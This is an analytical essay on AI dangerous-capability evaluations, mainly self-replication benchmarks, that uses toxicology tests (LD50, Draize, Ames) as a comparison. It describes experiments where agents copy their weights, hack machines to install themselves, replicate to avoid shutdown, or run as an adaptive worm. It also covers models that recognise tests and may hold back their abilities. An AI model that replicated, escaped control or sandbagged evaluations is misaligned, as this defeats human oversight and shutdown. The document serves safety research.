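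Governments took up the subject more tentatively. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made "autonomous systems" one of its four testing areas. AISI wrote in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, before it changed its name in February 2025, that it had only begun to identify thresholds and wanted to define in advance which results would cross them. It considered the science too young for an evaluator to certify a system as safe. It also noted that evaluators who rely on a proxy need evidence that the proxy is appropriate, but that evidence was still missing for replication.

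### RepliBench

In April 2025 AISI published RepliBench, the most systematic replication test so far. Its designers identified four broad abilities a model would need to spread across the internet: obtaining its own weights, obtaining computing power and the money to pay for it, installing itself on that computing power, and staying there. They wrote 86 tasks in 20 families to cover these abilities. Some tasks require the model to buy computing power from a cloud provider, and others require it to pass the identity checks that financial services run on new customers.

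The best model in the original paper, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, where a task counted as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded. On the hardest version of each family's tasks, it scored above 50% in nine families. AISI concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating, but were improving quickly.

AISI later tracked 11 of the 20 families over time in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models did best at simplified versions of the early steps, obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install themselves and keep their access.

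Testing the steps separately shows which step is holding a model back. It also produces scores that rise gradually, whereas an all-or-nothing test might stay at zero until one model suddenly passes. Evaluators can also run it without releasing anything that spreads. But it is hard to draw a conclusion about the whole task from the separate scores. If a model succeeds at each of four steps 60% of the time, and the steps are independent, it will complete all four in a row only about 13% of the time (0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13). If it can try ten times, its chance of completing all four at least once rises to about 75%. The same scores can therefore be reassuring or alarming, depending on whether a failed attempt gets the model caught.

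RepliBench leaves open how often a model could try again. AISI points out that the tasks are simplified, and that a model in the real world would have to complete the steps in sequence while staying undetected. AISI writes that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate, or that it would try to unprompted. The benchmark gives good evidence that the component skills improved between 2023 and 2025, but how its results relate to replication outside a test is still disputed, as it was for the 12 tasks.

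### The "red line" experiments

While AISI was finding gaps in what models could do, the Fudan group reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024) that models could already replicate themselves. The group tested Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B, open-weight models that anyone can download and run. The researchers gave each model a command line on a computer that held the model's own files and told it to replicate itself "as a running instance on the local device". A trial counted as a success if a separate working copy was running at the end. Llama succeeded in 5 of 10 trials and Qwen in 9 of 10. In one failure, the agent suspected a conflict and shut down the process running its own language model, which ended the trial.

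The group's larger experiment, published in March 2025, covered 32 models. Each had to log in to a simulated cloud service, obtain a fresh virtual machine, copy its weights and software across, install programs the researchers had deliberately left out, and start the copy. Eleven models completed the task at least once in ten trials. The best succeeded in 70% of its trials, and Qwen 2.5 14B, which can run on a personal computer, succeeded in 30%.

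OpenAI and Google had reported that stronger models could not replicate. Pan and colleagues concluded that the companies had not brought out their models' full ability. Their own agents followed a more structured routine, which made the model explain its situation, list what was missing and plan three steps ahead. The criticism has some merit, because loading an open-source model onto a cloud machine, which GPT-4o failed to do in 2024, sounds much like what small open-weight models did at Fudan. Better elicitation may explain part of the gap, but the companies had not published enough about their tools for anyone to repeat their tests, so nobody outside them can determine how much.

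Most of the disagreement, however, comes from what counted as "replication". The open-weight models in the Fudan test started with access to their own weights, whereas a closed model such as GPT-4o would first have to steal its weights from its developer. Pan and colleagues chose open-weight models because a copy that depended on OpenAI's servers would stop when OpenAI switched them off.

The Fudan models also faced few of the obstacles that RepliBench covers. The instructions contained the login credentials, and the target machine had a powerful graphics processor and the basic software already installed. The models did not have to earn money, prove an identity or hide from anyone. The experiment tested installation and left out most of what comes before and after it. Installation itself can also vary in difficulty, and it was one of the steps that leading models struggled with in AISI's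 version.

The standard for calling a model capable also differed, with one success in ten trials enough for the Fudan list. That rule is defensible for a test meant to find the most a model can do, but it makes the count of 11 depend partly on luck. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten trials, so one model could easily make the list while an equally able one did not.

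The first Fudan paper also reports that a model used replication to avoid being shut down. In that test, the researchers added code that caught the shutdown signal and sent the model an instruction to replicate before it stopped. The result shows what a person could build with such a model, but it is not evidence that the model would try to survive on its own. The second paper reports cases in which a model copied itself without explicit instructions, which is more relevant to that question.

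Both sets of results can be right. Some open-weight models of 2024 could copy themselves onto a machine they already had access to, and neither experiment tested whether they could survive on the open internet. A regulator whose rule said "the model must not pass a self-replication test" could not have told which of these findings counted.

### Rethinking the threat

By then the companies and METR were already changing their minds about what to test for. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced its replication threshold with a checkpoint for autonomous abilities. Reaching the checkpoint would prompt more testing and preparation but, unlike reaching the old threshold, would not automatically require stronger safeguards. The revised policy also added thresholds for AI systems that could automate AI research.

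The following month METR published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, which described how a population of uncontrolled AI agents might arise. A model would first have to get out of its developer's control, through theft, open release or its own escape. Its copies would then have to earn money, buy computing power and hide from the authorities. METR found no decisive barrier to large-scale rogue replication if models became capable enough. In its later reports, METR defines rogue replication as the ability to acquire and maintain the resources needed to operate independently of humans, and to evade shutdown. Testing whether a model can install software on a machine provided for it measures only a small part of that ability.

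In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework and moved autonomous replication to its "research categories", which cover abilities that might cause severe harm but do not yet meet its criteria for formal tracking. AI self-improvement stayed a tracked category, along with biological and chemical weapons and cybersecurity.

METR's assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in late 2025 shows how the question changed in practice, because it judged the risk of rogue replication without relying on a replication test. METR considered rogue replication very unlikely from that model or from those OpenAI might build in the next six months. It measured how long a software task the model could complete, projected the trend forward, and expected even an optimistic projection to stay below tasks that take an expert 20 hours. METR judged that an agent would have to be more reliable than that to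 survive against police and fraud investigators. It also relied on its observation that agents able to solve hard hour-long programming tasks had made catastrophic errors in everyday work like stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party.

The argument is plausible, and it takes account of defenders, which RepliBench mostly does not. But METR's choice of 20 hours is a judgement about a harm nobody has observed, and the forecast ran only to April 2026. METR also relied on assurances from OpenAI that it could not verify, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text before publication. METR's *Progress Report* (2025), from the same autumn, listed among its aims a better understanding of how benchmark scores relate to real-world capabilities.

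There is a good case for companies with limited testing time to test for automated AI research first. A model could speed up the development of its successors while working openly for its developer, without having to steal its own weights or deceive a bank. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reports Anthropic's view that AI systems may soon be able to design, build and train more capable successors on their own. OpenAI had published similar concerns in December 2025.

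### Where replication testing stands in 2026

The companies seem to have gone further since. According to the website Live in the Future, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from early 2026, dropped self-replication entirely, and no replication result would now trigger new safeguards at either Anthropic or OpenAI. This fits the direction of the earlier revisions, but a little-known website is weak evidence for a policy's wording. METR's publications also suggest a shift away from replication. Its 2026 titles concern automated research, misalignment and the monitoring of AI agents, and none mentions replication. Titles are only a rough guide to what an organisation tests, though, and METR evaluated both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 before release.

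In the same year, researchers outside these formal assessments began to report agents completing the whole sequence. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) describes agents that broke into a target machine and set up a copy of themselves there. Open-weight models did this against simple targets, and frontier models succeeded substantially more often. Live in the Future attributes the work to the research group Palisade and reports an 81% success rate for an Anthropic model. It also says that the targets ran a web application with a flaw that a competent administrator would have fixed, and that the researchers told the agents to replicate and let their commands run without review.

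A month later, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) described a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer, that used a language model to choose its method of attack. The model was small enough to run on a single graphics processor. The researchers released the worm from one machine into an isolated virtual network. Individual attempts to break in often failed, but the copies already running kept retrying the difficult machines until one of the copies succeeded. RepliBench's component scores leave out this effect of repeated attempts.

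Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, studied replication on cheap household devices. The two Anthropic researchers had a model of 9 billion parameters try to get a language model running on nine types of hardware, and it succeeded on eight. They found that models of up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the steps of replication separately but made mistakes when they had to combine them, so testing only the separate steps would have overestimated those models' ability to replicate. The larger open-weight model GLM-5.2 completed the whole sequence. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reports in *Claude团队又搞事* (2026) that GLM-5.2 reached all eight machines on an isolated network in four of five runs and seven machines in the fifth.

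The old argument over definitions resumed immediately. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) noted that the researchers had removed some security steps from the tests. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) records the objection that the experiments did not show self-replication because the controlling model ran elsewhere. The critics are right that "self-replication" is the wrong word, since GLM-5.2 installed a smaller model, of 8 billion parameters, that did not direct the spread. The experiment does show that an AI system can install another across unfamiliar machines. Zhou and Freeman extrapolated from how quickly small models have improved to forecast that they would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026.

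These studies also change what the test should predict. ARC Evals was worried about a model that escapes human control. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* discusses both that risk and the risk that a person deliberately releases a self-copying agent. The person can supply the weights, the first computer and the instruction to spread, so the model has much less to do. A test score could therefore be useful for predicting the threat from malicious software even if it is of little use for predicting escape.

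### What holds this test in place, and what does not

Several of the mechanisms that entrenched toxicology tests are visible here, most clearly shared vocabulary. The October 2023 survey used both the term ARA and the 12 tasks within months of their publication, and OpenAI used the same term for GPT-4o. The common name made different tests look interchangeable, which is how one document came to report a "self-replication" score of 0% and another a score of 90%.

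The small number of evaluators also helped make these tests standard. Much of the early method came from ARC Evals, and later evaluators kept its choices, such as having the agent install an open-source language model. The thresholds also spread by precedent, as the animal tests had. Three companies adopted closely related ones within nine months, when none of them could have compared a test score with an outcome.

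Researchers have also begun to judge new tests by comparing them with earlier ones. Pan and colleagues supported their experiment by showing that it covered the same milestones as the tests of ARC Evals, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. This comparison shows that the tests have similar parts, but not that any of them predicts replication in the wild.

Replication tests mostly lack the mechanisms that made the LD50 test hard to remove. No system like chemical warning labels depended on a replication score, so OpenAI could reclassify the ability by revising its own document. Old results also give no one a reason to keep the test. A chemical's LD50 from 1985 is still useful if the chemical is still on sale, but GPT-4's failure in 2023 doesn't help anyone judge a model from 2026. And no industry of contract laboratories depended on selling the test. Anthropic downgraded replication from a threshold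 to a checkpoint after 13 months, whereas the OECD kept its LD50 guideline for 21 years.

Easy removal can also leave gaps in testing. The companies demoted replication because they had come to consider other dangers more pressing or better defined. They published no finding that the tests predicted badly, and they had no outcomes on which to base one. Models have since begun to complete the whole sequence in simplified settings, but a good result no longer seems to trigger anything at the two companies. Cybersecurity tests fill part of the gap by measuring whether a model can break into a machine, but they don't necessarily measure whether it can then get a language model running on unfamiliar hardware. Zhou and Freeman's small model succeeded at that step eight times out of nine.

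## Checking whether a test gives the same result when repeated

The dispute over the Fudan group's replication results showed that two teams' scores may differ because the models differ or because the teams ran their tests differently. Toxicologists separate these two causes by repeating a test. One laboratory tests the same substance several times, with the same staff and equipment, to see how much the result varies under the same conditions. Several laboratories then run a ring test, in which they all test the same coded samples, so that nobody's expectations affect the scoring. An analyst calculates how often the results agree, overall and within each category of result.

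A test with a written guideline still needs this check. OECD guidelines deliberately let laboratories choose some details, such as the strain of animal and the statistics, so two laboratories can follow the same guideline and do slightly different things. Karmaus and colleagues call agreement between such studies "replicability", and reserve "reproducibility" for repeats with identical methods. Different laboratories' results agree well for the Ames test but often don't for the Draize test, which measures eye irritation in rabbits.

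### The Draize rabbit eye test

The Draize test dates from 1944. A laboratory puts a tenth of a millilitre of a substance into a rabbit's eye and watches for up to 21 days. Staff score the clouding of the cornea from 0 to 4, damage to the iris from 0 to 2, redness from 0 to 3 and swelling from 0 to 4. Under the United Nations classification system, a substance is a severe irritant if the damage is serious or lasts the full 21 days. It is a moderate irritant if the damage heals within 21 days, and a mild one if it heals within seven.

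In one comparison that Karmaus and colleagues cite, 24 laboratories tested nine substances. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation as a percentage of the average, was between 42% and 59%. At 50%, about a third of laboratories testing a substance with an average score of 40 would report a score below 20 or above 60. Choosing one good laboratory would not have solved the problem, because when two laboratories each tested four substances on five occasions, the variation within a laboratory ranged from 3% to 65%.

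Regulators act on the category, so agreement between categories matters more than agreement between scores. Luechtefeld, Maertens and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of Draize Eye Irritation Testing and its Prediction*, examined 491 substances in the European Union's chemical registrations that had more than one usable Draize result. They calculated how likely each result was to follow another:

| First result | Repeat: severe | Repeat: moderate | Repeat: mild | Repeat: non-irritant |
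|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 73% | 16.1% | 0.4% | 10.4% |
| Moderate | 4.2% | 32.9% | 3.5% | 59.4% |
| Mild | 0.2% | 4% | 15.5% | 80.2% |
| Non-irritant | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.5% | 93.9% |

After a moderate or mild result, the most likely result of a second test was no irritation. Of the 86 substances with at least one mild result, 77 also had at least one non-irritant result. About one in ten severe results was followed by a non-irritant result. This disagreement is more dangerous because a severe irritant can permanently damage someone's sight.

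These figures are rough because they come from whatever studies companies filed, not from a planned comparison, and the files include results that companies carried over from similar substances. In a smaller analysis cited by Karmaus and colleagues, which combined the moderate and mild classes, 71% of the results in that combined class repeated. In both analyses, non-irritant results repeated at least 90% of the time.

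A single figure for overall agreement would hide most of this, because most chemicals do not irritate the eye. Among 1,860 studies of chemicals new to the European market, about 83% gave a non-irritant result, 10% a mild or moderate one and 7% a severe one (Adriaens, Barroso and colleagues, 2013, *Retrospective analysis of the Draize test for serious eye damage/eye irritation*). Suppose a laboratory retested 1,000 chemicals in those proportions, and the results repeated at the rates in the table. About 776 of the 826 non-irritants would agree, along with 50 of the 69 severe irritants and 38 of the 104 mild or moderate irritants. Overall agreement would be 86%, even though nearly two-thirds of the middle group would change category and seven severe irritants would test as non-irritant.

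Much of that 86% agreement would also arise by chance. Two unrelated sets of results with the same proportions would agree about 70% of the time because both would contain so many non-irritants. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Here kappa is (0.86 − 0.70) ÷ (1 − 0.70), or about 0.5.

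Other toxicology tests are also least repeatable in the middle categories. In the skin irritation test, results in the two outer categories repeat 86% and 92% of the time, while those in the two middle categories repeat 64% and 45% of the time. This is partly because a middle result can move in either direction. But regulators most need tests for substances in the middle categories, because most people can recognise a substance that destroys the eye without a test.

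In 1971, Weil and Scala published a study of how much results varied within and between laboratories. According to Luechtefeld and colleagues, people often played down such findings, arguing that the studies predated OECD guidelines and good laboratory practice. The European files weaken that argument because the number of Draize tests in them peaks around 1985, after both were introduced. In 2016, the Draize test was still the reference method for eye irritation. The OECD had accepted laboratory methods that identify severe irritants or non-irritants, but none that fully replaced the rabbit test.

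### Repeating an AI test

An AI model can score differently when it repeats the same test, even though the model itself is a fixed set of numbers. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured this by running 12 combinations of model, agent software and temperature (a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word). Each combination was run ten times on the same 500 programming tasks, for a total of 60,000 runs. Depending on the combination, the highest and lowest of its ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

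Setting the temperature to 0 didn't make the results repeatable, even though the model is then supposed to always pick the most probable word. The software that runs models rounds numbers slightly differently depending on the hardware and on which requests it processes together, and this can change which word is picked. Two runs often diverge within the first few percent of the text, and the agent then works on a different solution in each.

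Results on individual tasks vary more between runs than the overall score does. *WatchPoint* (2026), a benchmark for web development, compared two sets of first attempts by the same model at temperature 0, and 113 of the 980 tasks changed between pass and fail. In *AgentLens* (2026), one model took the same test five times. Its overall score was steady, with a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale, but its results on 16 of the 32 scenarios changed between pass and fail. As with the Draize test, the steady total came from the easy cases. If a dangerous capability had depended on one of those 16 scenarios, a single run could have shown the capability as either present or absent.

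Comparing two models or agents takes more repeats than measuring one. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, running each of six pairings of agent and model 52 times. A typical pairing's scores varied more between identical runs than the six pairings' average scores differed from one another. When two pairings were compared using three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. The researchers estimated that telling the pairings apart would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

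None of these experiments tested a dangerous capability. But many cybersecurity and autonomous replication tests also require an agent to take many steps, each depending on earlier ones, so evaluators should expect similar variation until they have measured it.

Evaluators also have to decide how to combine the results of repeated runs. One model in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and only 15.5% on all five. An employer choosing a coding assistant might care most about the 15.5% figure, but for a dangerous capability the 52.9% figure is often more relevant, because an attacker who can retry needs to succeed only once. A report that doesn't say which figure it gives could mislead readers, since the highest here is more than three times the lowest.

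### What a score on 20 tasks can show

Dangerous-capability tests often contain few tasks, because experts have to write and check each one. If a company's threshold is a pass rate of 30%, a model that passes 4 of 20 tasks, or 20%, appears to be safely below it.

A score of 4 passes out of 20 leaves wide uncertainty about a model's true pass rate. The 95% confidence interval, calculated with the exact binomial method, runs from about 6% to 44%, with the 30% threshold well inside it. A model with a true rate at the lower limit would pass 4 or more tasks in only 2.5% of such tests, and a model at the upper limit would pass 4 or fewer in only 2.5%. If the true rate were exactly 30%, a model would pass 4 or fewer tasks about 24% of the time.

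With 20 tasks, the whole interval would be below 30% only if the model passed 0 or 1, and above 30% only if it passed 11 or more. With 2 to 10 passes, the interval would include 30%, so the test couldn't settle whether the model is above or below the threshold. If the model passed 40 of 200 tasks instead, the score would still be 20%, but the interval would shrink to about 15% to 26%, and the model would be below the threshold with reasonable confidence. A company that wants to be cautious with a short test can decide in advance to treat the threshold as crossed unless the upper end of the interval is below it.

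Evaluators often use a simpler formula, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which relies on the central limit theorem and works well only for large samples. For 4 out of 20 it gives about 2% to 38%, which makes the model look safer than the exact method does. When a model fails all 20 tasks, the formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that the model could never succeed, while the exact method gives an upper limit of about 17%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends replacing the formula with better-suited methods and points out that tasks are often related. If ten of the 20 tasks depend on the same skill, the test contains less information than 20 independent tasks would, and even the exact interval is too narrow.

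Running each of the 20 tasks ten times would produce 200 results, but that wouldn't be the same as running 200 different tasks. The evaluator would know more precisely how often the model passes those 20 tasks, but would learn nothing more about how it performs on others.

### Changing the prompt, the tools and the graders

Repeating a test under identical conditions doesn't reveal the differences that arise when another team runs it. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest joint exercise so far by national AI institutes, which involved eight countries and the European Commission. The participants deliberately changed the test conditions. In the cybersecurity half of the exercise, they ran two open-weight models, Model E and Model F, on two sets of hacking puzzles. Each model attempted each puzzle ten times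 under standard conditions. In the easier set of 79 puzzles, Model E solved 49% of the puzzles on some attempts but not others, and Model F did so for 57%. Uncertainty about the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

The institutes then varied one condition at a time. Adding instructions to reason step by step lowered Model E's success rate on the easier puzzles from 67.5% to about 62%. A different variation lowered Model F's from 56.5% to 50.8%. A statistical analysis of all the variations found no significant effect of the prompt, so these drops may be mostly noise, but they would still change a model's verdict if the threshold fell between the two rates. Removing a tool had less effect than expected because the models found workarounds, such as running Python from the command line. Temperature affected one of the models, which is Model E in the detailed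 results but Model F in the closing summary, so a team relying on the summary would adjust the wrong model.

The other half of the exercise tested whether agents would commit fraud or leak private information, using 156 tasks in each of nine languages. People and two AI judges graded the agents' actions, and the organisers hid the AI judges' verdicts from the people. One AI judge disagreed with the people on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. The AI judges were usually more lenient than the people, and in one case they classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. People also disagreed among themselves, for instance over whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

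A disagreement rate of 25% is worse than it sounds, because graders agree on many transcripts by chance. If a person and an AI judge each pass 40% of the transcripts, they will agree 52% of the time by chance, so 75% agreement gives a Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, of only about 0.48. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) proposes minimums for a related statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, of 0.70 for scores that concern safety and 0.80 for those that decide whether a company releases a system. Kappa suits two fixed graders who both score every item, while alpha also works when graders change or skip items. The cut-offs are one researcher's proposals, but evaluators can't apply any such cut-off without a chance-corrected statistic, and 26 of the 55 papers on agent evaluation that Caban surveyed reported none. Caban chose the papers to illustrate particular problems, so the share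 across the field may differ.

Singapore ran the main fraud and privacy tests on behalf of the group, and in the cybersecurity half each institute varied different conditions after a shared baseline, so the exercise was not a ring test of the kind toxicologists run. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) examined all three joint exercises that the institutes' network has published and found that the institutes leading each one also ran the models, while other members often contributed tasks, translations or grading. This is a sensible way to share work, but it gives little evidence on whether separate institutes would reach the same conclusion.

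In a closer equivalent to the trials used for chemicals, several institutes would receive the same written protocol and access to a few models under code names, with one model included twice. Each institute would prepare its own prompts and tools within the protocol, and an analyst would compare the verdicts for each model and capability level. Code names would hide identities less well than they do for chemicals, since evaluators might recognise a model from its style or ask the model who made it. Including one model twice would still show how consistent each institute's own verdicts are.

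### Why a low score is weaker evidence than a high one

Chance errors in the Draize test mostly make chemicals look less irritating than they are. Adriaens and colleagues pooled the scores of individual rabbits, drew three at random 10,000 times, and classified each set of three as if it came from a test of one chemical. At least 11% of severe irritants could have been classified as moderate or mild, and about 12% of moderate or mild irritants as non-irritant. Fewer than 1% of chemicals could have moved to a more severe class. This is partly because the rules classify a substance as a severe irritant if even one rabbit has lasting damage, and a laboratory may happen to use three rabbits that all recover.

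Tests of what an AI model can do have a similar bias, because a model can easily fail a hard task it is capable of but can't usually complete one by accident. Weak elicitation can have a large effect. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka cite an experiment by Lewis (2026) that kept the model and the 169 programming tasks the same and changed only how the agent software managed the model's limited working memory. The number solved rose from 43 to 72. If two evaluators had each used one version and reported only the scores, readers might have concluded that they had tested different models.

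Faulty tasks also lower scores. In the joint exercise, the instructions for one hacking puzzle gave the wrong name for a file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another puzzle, the models couldn't download a file that a person could open in an ordinary browser, and both models failed all ten times. The result looked highly reliable because every repeat had the same fault.

Repeating a test also doesn't help if the model recognises the test and behaves differently because of it. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, and warn that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. A model that held back whenever it recognised a test would get consistent scores that understated its abilities, and averaging more of them would only make evaluators more confident in the result.

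Recognising a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In the fraud tests, some agents remarked that they were in a simulation and carried out the harmful task anyway, while warning against doing so in real life. Those agents might have refused a real request. It is therefore unclear whether recognition leads testers to overestimate or underestimate a model's willingness to cause harm. In tests of what a model can do, recognition mostly leads them to underestimate its ability.

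When two competent evaluators get different scores on a capability test, the higher score is usually a better guide than the average to what the model can do, provided someone has read the transcripts. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found that ten of their 312 runs broke the rules about which data the agent could use, including the seven runs with the highest scores. An evaluator who took the best score without reading that run's transcript would have measured rule-breaking instead of skill.

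Evaluators can partly check their elicitation by giving the model more resources until the score stops rising. In the joint exercise, success levelled off before the models had used a million tokens (fragments of words) on a puzzle, and doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million added almost nothing, so the limit probably wasn't holding these two models back. Better agent software might still have helped, and the institutes caution that more capable models may make better use of a higher token limit. They also recommend making simulated tools behave like the real ones, to avoid errors and to give models fewer clues that they are in a test.

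### What a report must disclose

Another team can repeat a test only if the first team describes it fully. STREAM is a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, developed after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. It has 28 criteria, and a report earns a full point, half a point or nothing for each. The criteria that bear most directly on repeating a test include these:

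| Subject | Minimum, for half a point | Also needed for a full point |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | How many the model attempted | The size of the original test and how the evaluator chose a subset |
| Scoring | The form of answer required | Unusual scoring rules and any changes to the designer's method |
| Human graders | Whether agreement was high | A statistic such as Cohen's kappa |
| Automated grader | Whether anyone checked it against people or another grader | The level of agreement, or why nobody checked |
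| Model version | Which versions the evaluator tested, and with which safeguards | If none was the released version, an estimate of the difference in ability |
| Meaning of the score | Whether it could be strong evidence for or against a capability | The score ranges that would count, and whether the evaluator set them before the test |

STREAM also requires the number of runs, a measure of uncertainty, results under alternative conditions and a sufficiently detailed description of elicitation. For an agent task, that description has to cover at least the settings the joint exercise varied: the prompt, tools, temperature, token limit and number of attempts.

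Small omissions from a report can prevent others from repeating a test. McCaslin and colleagues cite OpenAI's report on its o3 model, for which the company turned a published multiple-choice test of laboratory protocols into an open-ended one. This made the test harder and more realistic, but another team's scores on the published version wouldn't be comparable with OpenAI's. The report on the joint exercise also omits the models' names, identifying them only by letter.

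Naming the model may not be enough to make a test exactly repeatable either. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka recorded the names of the models they used, but the companies hosting those models could change the software behind a name without notice. The developer has to keep the tested version and make it available.

A high STREAM score means that a report is informative, not that the test was good or the model safe. A company could earn full marks for describing a badly designed test, which would give readers the information they need to criticise it. STREAM is meant for sets of questions and tasks, and warns that it is not sufficient for red-teaming or uplift trials.

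Some details are too dangerous to publish, such as questions about how to modify a pathogen. STREAM allows a company to leave them out of its report if it gives them to an independent body, such as a national AI institute, and includes that body's statement. The public then has to rely on the statement, and the independent body may be the only outsider able to repeat the test.

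## Checking whether a test predicts what it is used to predict

Evaluators check whether a repeatable score also supports the conclusion people draw from it by applying the test to items whose danger they can establish in some other way, then counting how often the results agree. Toxicologists did this several times for the Ames test, a quick bacterial test for carcinogens. Early studies put its accuracy near 90%, but a later one put it near 60%, more than a decade after companies and regulators had begun to use the test.

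### The two-by-two table

The second verdict comes from a reference standard. Researchers used to call this the "gold standard", but *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values* explains that many have switched to the plainer term because they doubt such standards are beyond dispute. For the Ames test, the standard was usually the rodent cancer test, which is itself a proxy for cancer in people.

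Each item then falls into one of four groups:

| | Dangerous by the reference standard | Harmless by the reference standard |
|---|---|---|
| Test positive | a | b |
| Test negative | c | d |

Sensitivity, the share of dangerous items flagged, is a ÷ (a + c), and specificity, the share of harmless items cleared, is d ÷ (b + d). Someone with a test result usually wants to know how likely it is to be right. That probability is the positive predictive value, a ÷ (a + b), for a positive result and the negative predictive value, d ÷ (c + d), for a negative result.

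Both predictive values depend on how common dangerous items are. Suppose a test has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 93%, and a laboratory applies it to 1,000 items:

| | 500 of 1,000 are dangerous | 100 of 1,000 are dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, test positive (a) | 450 | 90 |
| Harmless, test positive (b) | 35 | 63 |
| Dangerous, test negative (c) | 50 | 10 |
| Harmless, test negative (d) | 465 | 837 |
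| Positive results that are right | 93% | 59% |
| Negative results that are right | 90% | 99% |

The test is equally good in both columns. But in the second column there are nine harmless items for every dangerous one, so a 7% error rate on harmless items is enough to produce 63 false alarms beside 90 correct ones. If p is the share of items that are dangerous, the positive predictive value is:

(p × sensitivity) ÷ [p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)]

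*Describing the validity of carcinogen screening tests* (Cooper, Saracci and Cole, 1979) applied this reasoning to published Ames results for 283 chemicals. The test had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 87%. Because 62% of the chemicals were carcinogens, 92% of the positive results were right. If only 10% had been carcinogens, the figure would have been 44%, and at 1%, about 7%. A company that expected the 92% figure to hold when it screened thousands of ordinary chemicals would have greatly overestimated how many of its positive results were right.

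Cooper and colleagues also objected to rating tests by their positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are correct, because it shows little about how many dangers a test misses. For a test with 95% sensitivity and specificity, used where 10% of items are dangerous, the positive predictive value is about 68%. If sensitivity drops to 80%, the test misses four times as many dangerous items, but its positive predictive value only falls to 64%. If specificity drops to 80% instead, it falls to 35%. Cooper and colleagues recommended reporting sensitivity and specificity separately, along with the substances used and the rule for calling a result positive, since a stricter rule raises specificity but lowers sensitivity.

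The share of AI models that are dangerous is likely to rise, because each generation can do more than the last. As it rises, a company that keeps using the same test will get less reliable negative results, even if the test's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. A negative result from the test in the table is wrong about 1% of the time when one model in ten is dangerous, and about 10% of the time when half of them are.

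### How the Ames test spread

The Ames test uses *Salmonella* bacteria that can't grow without the nutrient histidine. A laboratory puts them on a plate with very little histidine and adds the chemical being tested. It also adds an extract of rat liver, because an animal's body may convert a harmless chemical into a harmful one. Bacteria that mutate in the right way can make their own histidine and grow into visible colonies. If clearly more colonies appear than on a plate without the chemical, the chemical causes mutations.

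A rodent cancer test cost about $150,000 per chemical, while commercial laboratories eventually offered the Ames test for $200. Ames also gave his bacteria free to anyone who asked. He began sharing early versions in the late 1960s, and a researcher at the US Food and Drug Administration received some on his first day of work in July 1969.

| Date | Adoption | Evidence on prediction |
|---|---|---|
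| 1969–1974 | Ames supplies bacteria to universities, companies and agencies | The US National Cancer Institute starts comparing mutation tests in 1972 |
| December 1975 | | Ames's laboratory reports a sensitivity of 90% |
| 1976 | 75 industrial and drug companies use the test | |
| 1976–1977 | The test contributes to the case against a flame retardant | |
| 1978 | | A blind study by a chemical company finds similar accuracy |
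| 1981 | Published results cover more than 1,000 chemicals | |
| 1984–1986 | | A US government programme releases rodent results for many new chemicals |
| May 1987 | | Tennant and his co-authors report agreement of about 60% |

The companies using the test in 1976 had some good evidence for it. But that evidence came from chemicals that researchers had selected to try out mutation tests, and the harder check didn't come until 1987.

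The US government also ruled out some tests for reasons that were sensible but had no bearing on how well they predicted cancer. In 1974 a health department committee began comparing bacterial and cell tests. It dropped one test because it was patented, and another partly because a committee member had developed it. The committee kept a test on mouse cells that few laboratories used, and being kept gave that test a large advantage over its rivals.

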